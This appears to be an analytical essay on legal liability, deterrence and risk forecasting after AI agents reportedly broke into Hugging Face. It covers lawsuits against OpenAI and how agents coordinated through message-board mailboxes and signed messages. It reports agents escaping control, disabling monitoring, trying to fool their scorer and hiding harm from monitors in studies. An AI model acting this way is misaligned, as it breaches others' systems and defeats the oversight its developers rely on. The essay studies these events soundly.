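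Many of the agents wrote that they had no permission. Companies are often legally responsible for what their employees know and do at work, so one could argue that OpenAI should be responsible for what its agents knew. But an agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so a court would have to extend the rule to cover it. That would be a big step in a criminal case, because the company could then be guilty of an intentional crime that no human there intended.

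### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The main court cases so far are civil. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were "running amok", according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC thought this was the first public case that tried to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

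LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime statute. It also relies on AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Ruling out that defence does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and a defendant can still dispute what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable.

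Another difficulty is that the agents attacked Hugging Face, which is not a party to the case. The computer crime statute lets the owner of a computer sue, so LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law instead. That law lets a plaintiff who has lost money or property challenge a business practice for breaking another law. To show such a loss, LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and others about the attack. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from an association of doctors in 2023, so this one has some chance.

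LASST is seeking an order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. If OpenAI did not act knowingly in July, the same thing could happen again without OpenAI breaking the order. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The BBC believed it was the first by a US state over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Bonta's case depends less on what OpenAI knew about the intrusion. In the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accuses the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without the safeguards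 needed to protect the public. Proving that a company knew its tests were dangerous is much easier than proving that it knew its agents were inside a particular network.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) gives the fullest account of the claims. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored signs that its agents had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed his investigation. OpenAI officials allegedly told his office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the company would not give details of all the incidents it knew about.

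The suit has two legal bases. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which also covers deceptive business practices, so part of the case would stand even if OpenAI were not responsible for what its agents did. The other is public nuisance, a doctrine that states have used against polluters and makers of lead paint. It usually concerns harm to a whole community, which makes it an awkward fit for a break-in at one company. Bonta answers that OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure and the public at risk, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

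Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up the profits from them and repay what others lost. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled, but the order to change practices and the loss of profits would probably matter more than the penalties.

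According to Smalley, OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. It pointed to the technical and independent reports on the attack, its stronger safeguards and its notices to affected organisations. The point about other labs may not help OpenAI much in court, because the attack is harder to call unforeseeable if every major lab had identified the problem. OpenAI could still argue that it had been about as careful as its competitors.

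The case is at an early stage. A week after it began, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Bonta had defended it in his newsletter. No court had tested his allegations by then.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, accusing the company of releasing a product it knew could harm consumers. On 28 September, the state asked for a temporary injunction against developing models without independent oversight. On 12 November, four nonprofits asked a California court to freeze the development of the most advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted a day later that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

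Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) states that AI systems are "already autonomously breaking the law". One of the nonprofits' examples is an Anthropic model that gave Philadelphia's police a false report. However, only a person or an organisation can be a defendant. Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

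### When a state is behind the agent

A separate set of rules, which the UN's International Law Commission drew up in 2001, covers when a state is responsible for an attack. A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, such as its army or an intelligence service, even if officials exceed their orders. It is also responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its "direction or control".

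The International Court of Justice has applied a strict test of control. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Nicaraguan rebels known as the contras. But it did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because the evidence did not show that Washington had controlled the operations in which they took place.

Anthropic called the group behind the September 2025 espionage campaign "state-sponsored", but that doesn't settle whether China is legally responsible. If the group's members were Chinese intelligence officers, China is responsible for the whole campaign, including the parts Claude carried out. If they were contractors, holding China responsible would require showing that officials had instructed them or controlled the operation. Claude's share of the work makes little difference in either case, because the operators chose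 the targets and approved the main steps.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent chooses the targets. The rule on direction and control is about people, so it makes more sense to treat the agent as equipment and ask who launched it. Suppose an intelligence service tells an agent to find out about a rival's missiles, and the agent breaks into a hospital that treated one of the missile engineers. The service launched the agent, so its government is responsible for the intrusion even though no official thought of the hospital. The intrusion may not have broken international law, however, because some rules forbid only deliberate acts and states disagree about how far the law restricts spying on foreign networks.

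Suppose a contractor launched the agent. The government can argue that it asked only for information about missiles, and the contractor can argue that the agent picked the hospital. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that states remain responsible for the operations they deploy, but that this responsibility is much harder to establish when an agent picks targets or goes beyond its original instructions. They also worry that contractors and proxies may be among the first to use such agents, which would make attacks easier to deny. A court could still hold the state responsible by treating an order that leaves the choice of target to an agent as an order to attack any target it would foreseeably choose. That would go further than the test the International Court of Justice applied to the contras.

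A state may also have no part in an attack by agents from its territory. According to the nonprofits' complaint, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government healthcare database. The United States is not responsible for that under either rule unless an official directed it. It does have a duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states, but whether it breached that duty also depends on what someone knew.

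European law fills little of this gap. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which Csernatoni and Pawlak consider a serious omission because some of the most dangerous agents may be built for those purposes. They argue that EU rules concentrate on checking products before sale, but an agent's behaviour can change once it has new tools and data. They recommend logs of what agents do, and political approval for high-risk uses. A record of that approval would help show what a government had directed.

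### Finding someone to deter

Punishment deters people only if they think they might be punished. The people who intend attacks by agents are often hard to find, and the companies that can easily be found may not have intended any attack. The operator of exploit_agent probably broke both the federal and the California statute, but Google did not name a person, group or state as the operator.

Leaving an agent to work alone may also remove some of the clues to who deployed it. Anthropic linked the 2025 campaign to China partly by the operators' office hours, and a system that runs all night shows no such pattern. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect attribution to become more vulnerable to false signals from machines. They mention Moltbook, a social network for agents, where about 17,000 people were behind more than 1.5 million accounts. One proposal would give every agent a cryptographic identity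 traceable to its owner. Criminals would have good reason to avoid this, so it would mostly help trace agents whose owners are not hiding, such as OpenAI's.

One reply is that someone can always be held responsible, since somebody built the agent, launched it or failed to supervise it. LASST takes this view, writing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The argument works well for the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had done all three. A company also has assets that a court can reach, and it can add monitoring more easily than any victim can.

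Liability based on supervision works less well for exploit_agent, where several companies may have built the models, a stranger launched the system, and some of the computing power may have been stolen. A firm that trained a model for ordinary programming could not supervise someone who had downloaded it. If courts still hold the most closely connected company that can pay damages liable, they may punish a firm that could have done little to prevent the attack.

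### Carelessness and intent

Even when the right company can be taken to court, it may face a weaker legal threat than a burglar does. The usual penalty for negligence is compensation, which a company can insure against or treat as a cost of working fast, whereas a manager can't pass on a prison sentence. A negligence suit also requires a victim who is willing to sue. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said there were "structural reasons" why Hugging Face was not taking action.

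The threat of liability is even weaker for very large harms, because nobody can pay more than they have. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in a thousand. It prevents $100 million of expected harm, so society should want it. But a company with $10 billion to lose saves only $10 million in expected damages, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Insurance may not cover the remaining damages. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

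A law against intentional break-ins gives a company little reason to take care if it never intends one. A rule that depends on knowledge can reward a developer for not monitoring its agents, since it then knows less about what they do. Negligence avoids this problem because it also covers what the developer should have known. But it may still discourage openness, because a company's disclosures can be used against it. LASST took much of its evidence from OpenAI's own technical report, and Bonta cites the company's disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring. Bonta also claims that OpenAI misled the public, which makes silence risky too.

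For a developer, then, negligence rules probably deter more than the existing computer crime statutes, though less than a credible threat of prison would. Legislators could make some kinds of carelessness a crime, as the US Clean Water Act does by allowing prison sentences for negligent pollution. A similar offence of running dangerous agents without monitoring them would give managers a personal reason to stop a test after the first warning, but it would do little more to deter exploit_agent's operator, who already faces prison if anyone can find them.

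## Whether misuse arguments now depend on general competence

A court deciding whether a developer was careless has to ask what the developer should have expected its agents to do, which depends on more than the agents' knowledge of hacking. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face partly because they kept trying after failures and worked out how to use systems that nobody had shown them. The original uplift argument didn't rely on abilities like these, so people could accept it whatever they thought of AI's prospects. Warnings about unattended attacks lose that advantage if they do rely on such abilities.

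### The extra premise

The case for thinking that they do runs as follows:

1. An uplift argument needs a model to supply only part of what an attacker lacks, and knowledge of one subject can be enough.
2. In an unattended attack nobody is there to supply the rest, so the agent has to plan, persist, recover from errors and use unfamiliar tools.
3. These abilities are general. An agent that has them when it hacks will have them in many other kinds of work.
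4. So a warning about unattended attacks assumes general agentic competence, and an uplift argument does not.

General agentic competence is the ability to plan, persist, recover and use unfamiliar tools across many kinds of task. This is much less than human-level intelligence, since an agent could have all of it and still be poor at judging people or research questions. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers dispute what "intelligence" and "generality" mean, which is a good reason to define competence by what an agent gets done. An agent can also be competent without having goals of its own. In the espionage campaign of September 2025, Claude planned its steps and fixed its errors in pursuit of the operators' goals.

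In tests, models with similar knowledge of dangerous subjects can differ widely in competence. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models. Their scores for knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fell in a fairly narrow band, from 0.58 to 0.74, while their scores for hacking and autonomous work varied much more. Qwen3-14B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had dangerous knowledge comparable to the other models' but was markedly worse at carrying out tasks. The choice of model would therefore have mattered more to someone who wanted an agent to run an attack than to someone who only wanted information.

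### Attacks that needed no competence

An unattended attack doesn't always require a competent agent. Robert Morris's 1988 program broke into computers with nobody directing it, even though it couldn't plan. exploit_agent is far more sophisticated, but it also seems to follow a fixed sequence of steps, from patch to attempted break-in.

In systems like these, the builder plans the attack before launch, which works as long as the targets resemble what the builder expected. A thief who will take whatever happens to be vulnerable may never need more than this. A spy who wants one particular company's files needs a system that can plan during the attack, because nobody knows at the start which flaws it will find or what they will give access to. The premise that misuse requires general competence therefore holds for unattended attacks on a chosen and reasonably well-defended target, but not for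 attacks on anyone who hasn't installed a patch.

The history of the tests fits this narrower version. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models had gone in eighteen months from almost no progress in attacking a simulated company network to completing more than half of the attack. AISI also saw older models recover badly from setbacks, a failure of general competence that more facts about hacking would not have fixed.

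### Success that a computer can check

A better objection is that competence at hacking may not be general. Success at hacking is unusually easy to check, for example by testing whether a password works. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning to train a model on huge numbers of hacking tasks without a person marking the results. A model trained this way might plan and persist very well inside a network but be very bad at everything else.

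Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable results and how well it does on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents wrote on open-ended AI research. Other results from the same month are similar. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

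Even within technical work, the results are uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in another category. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths projected from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google found in their own daily work. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Predicted dates for unattended attacks are doubtful for the same reason when they are based on benchmark trends.

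But the objection requires a gap between hacking and other work, and this evidence shows a gap between checkable and open-ended work. Programming and mathematics are checkable, like hacking, and skill seems to carry over among the three. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's 32-step range, on security tasks. Its skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in a deeplearning.ai newsletter. This is the best single piece of evidence that the abilities are general, though it depends on Anthropic's description of its own training.

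Agents are also weaker at open-ended work, though they can do some of it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own work at the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague, and the two best models scored 65% on average.

AI agents may be much better at some parts of an attack than others, because only some parts give quick feedback. An agent learns at once whether a password works, but it may not learn that defenders have noticed it until they lock it out. That could be why GPT-6 Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on Irregular's long attack scenarios but barely improved on evasion. The National Cyber Security Centre found that attacks by early 2026 models were noisy and fairly easy to detect, as *Sovereign by necessity*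 notes. If this explanation is right, an agent that is good at tasks whose results it can quickly check is capable of a fast and careless attack, but quiet espionage takes a kind of judgement that agents mostly still lack.

### Four days on a message board

The attack on Hugging Face is the strongest evidence for the thesis, because no fixed sequence of steps could have produced it. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, so the agents had to invent their own ways of working together. METR traced several of these inventions, including a mailbox that one agent created on the message board on 9 July so that others could leave it notes. No one used it. About five hours later, another agent found the main list too crowded and came up with the same idea, apparently independently. Others copied it, and one of the later mailboxes collected 124 entries.

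On 13 July an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off something it didn't intend. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, so that readers could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. (One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.)

The agents' plans also changed, from working out how to produce flags to fooling the scorer they imagined. Some tried to replace impossible targets with solvable ones. Others left behind scripts that would report on the scoring process after the agents had finished. On 11 July, hundreds of agents dropped such projects within hours because one of them had found a way into Hugging Face.

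This evidence calls for caution, partly because OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate on some tasks, which makes the cooperation itself less surprising than the mailboxes and signatures. METR also could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer in those days, and the check they were worried about didn't exist. This looks a lot like the chasm again, since the agents were good at steps whose results they could see but bad at asking whether the whole project made sense.

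In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026) treat this kind of failure as the main lesson. They argue that a truly general intelligence would notice when the world had made its instructions absurd and would stop to question them, whereas a language model can only extend a plot that somebody else has started. They therefore read the Hugging Face attack as showing the limits of AI's generality, not as a case of rogue AI.

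They are right that the attack is poor evidence that the agents had goals of their own. But their standard for generality is much higher than the one in the thesis, and an agent that falls short of their standard can still break into a company. Their description also fits the transcripts only partly, since a few agents stopped, called the attack unethical and left.

### The same abilities in a hired agent and an uncontrolled one

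A criminal who uses an AI agent wants it to get around obstacles without asking for help. An agent that does this is also harder to stop when nobody wants it to continue. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists "secret keeping" and "careful and decisive action" among the abilities that bear on whether the model could act against its developer. Both are also useful to a human burglar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes persuasion among the abilities that could help an AI system escape control, and phishing also relies on persuasion.

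Much of the overlap consists of ordinary skills. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* criticises current tests for examining dangerous properties mostly one at a time, without accounting for the harmless abilities those properties may depend on, such as running code and searching the web.

Developers tend to report evidence about misuse and loss of control under separate headings. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer of a language model called Beam used 50 hacking challenges from Irregular to test for autonomous skill. It considered the challenges a good proxy for cyber "uplift" because they were autonomous and difficult, and it rated loss of control separately, as "Limited". No human attacker took part, so the tests didn't measure uplift in the sense used in the earlier trials. A result about what a model does alone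 is at least as relevant to what it could do with nobody in charge as it is to how much it could help an attacker.

Huang and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure how the factors combine. They scored each of 13 models on harmful motives, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring, using 29 fairly short tasks, and multiplied the three scores. They then put the models through 400 longer simulations in which an agent could do something harmful and hide it from a monitor. The combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with how often a model did so. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95.

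Capability did not decide the outcome alone. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often.

In some of the published examples from the simulations, the instructions push the agent towards the harm, and one set tells it to keep a hidden copy of an attack program. An agent that complies is doing what it was told, so the same behaviour would be misuse if a criminal had written the instructions. The study therefore partly measures how useful the model would be to a human attacker. This makes it weaker as a forecast of loss of control, but a good illustration of how misuse and loss of control overlap.

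*The Missing Boundary* (2026) comes closest to denying the link on experimental grounds. In its experiments, neither pressure to reach a goal nor unsafe capability was enough by itself to produce loss of control. The rate rose from 0% to 55% when weakened constraints coincided with an opportunity to do something unsafe. In ten new settings with the same combination, the rate for individual models ranged from 30% to 92%.

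This is a good argument against inferring loss of control from skill alone. It doesn't refute the overlap, because skill can be necessary without being sufficient.

If developers could remove hacking skill and leave the rest, the overlap would matter less. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (*Capability-Gated Language Models*, 2026) tried to suppress a small model's knowledge of hacking, biology and chemistry by restricting parts of its network. On questions held back for a final check, the setting chosen to suppress hacking knowledge no longer did so, and the restrictions also made the model lose some of its other knowledge. They tested a very small model's answers to questions, so this is weak evidence about large agents.

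Huang and colleagues consider capability "tightly coupled" with usefulness, so they retrained one model against its worst motives instead of trying to remove capability. Its failure rate in the simulations fell from 32% to 25%, and its average score on general tests hardly changed. Such retraining may reduce attacks that nobody ordered, but the agent remains just as skilled if a criminal finds a way to make it obey.

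### Counting attacks without an attacker

The formula for July's attack had one term for attacks that people order and another for attacks that nobody orders. If r stands for q × p′, the chance that a run turns into a successful attack, it becomes

H = N × k × p × D + M × r × D′

Greater competence tends to raise both chances of success, p and p′. It may also raise M, the number of agent runs, because companies give more work to agents that do it well.

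The numbers in this example are invented. Two hundred attackers make five attempts each, and 3% of those attempts succeed. Companies start ten million runs a year, one in 100,000 becomes an attempted attack, and 10% of those attempts succeed. Each successful attack does $2 million of damage. Each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Situation | Ordered attacks | Attacks nobody ordered | Total |
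|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| Competence doubles both success rates | $120 million | $40 million | $160 million |
| Companies start three times as many runs | $120 million | $120 million | $240 million |
| Training makes unordered attempts ten times rarer | $120 million | $12 million | $132 million |

An uplift trial could detect the extra $60 million of ordered attacks in the second row. It would miss everything in the next column, including the rise from $20 million to $120 million caused only by agents becoming better and more popular.

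Multiplying M by r gives the right average even if the runs influence each other, but only if r comes from runs that had the same opportunity to influence each other. Suppose a company starts 10,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beginning an attack on its own. If the agents are isolated from each other, the average number of attackers is one, and there is a 63% chance that at least one attacks. Five or more would attack in only about one in 270 such batches.

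If the agents can read each other's messages and half of them join as soon as one attacks, there is still no attack in 37% of batches. In the rest, about 5,000 agents attack together, so the average is roughly 3,200 attackers per batch instead of one. Testing the agents separately would therefore underestimate the average number of attackers by a factor of thousands, and a tester who watched only one batch with no attack might think the agents were harmless.

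The real agents influenced each other at least that strongly. METR found that the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers.

Agents that affect each other also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If n agents behave alike with a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

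n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent observations. For 700 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten. Even agents that can't communicate are not fully independent if they are copies of one model stuck on the same impossible task.

Seven hundred agents in one company's network also do not cause 700 times the harm of one. This is another reason to count the whole group as one attack, and to estimate how often such groups form and how much damage each group does.

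### What doubters can keep

Many people who take AI seriously reject the idea that it is becoming generally intelligent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, object to treating AI as a "highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity". Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology*, also from the institute, think a dream from 1990s science fiction still distorts the debate.

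None of them has to give up the older argument. A model can still tell a novice something they could not have found elsewhere, and the test is still what the model adds to existing tools. Little changes in biology, since people still do most of the bench work. A criminal can still use a model for one expensive step and ordinary software for the rest, which is roughly how exploit_agent works. The usual remedies, such as installing patches sooner and arresting the people who launch attacks, don't depend on any view about general AI either. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect capable models to remain widely available, and want society to put more effort into withstanding the harm.

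Doubters have good reason to question forecasts of agents that conduct quiet campaigns for months against well-defended networks, or that keep themselves running while people try to shut them down, because nobody has yet demonstrated the competence this would take. But they can't set the second term of the formula to zero, because agents did attack Hugging Face, whatever one thinks of their intelligence. Doubters could argue that r is tiny outside hacking tests, and OpenAI's experiments with its ordinary ChatGPT set-up partly support that. Even so, with many millions of runs a year, a tiny r could produce attacks regularly.
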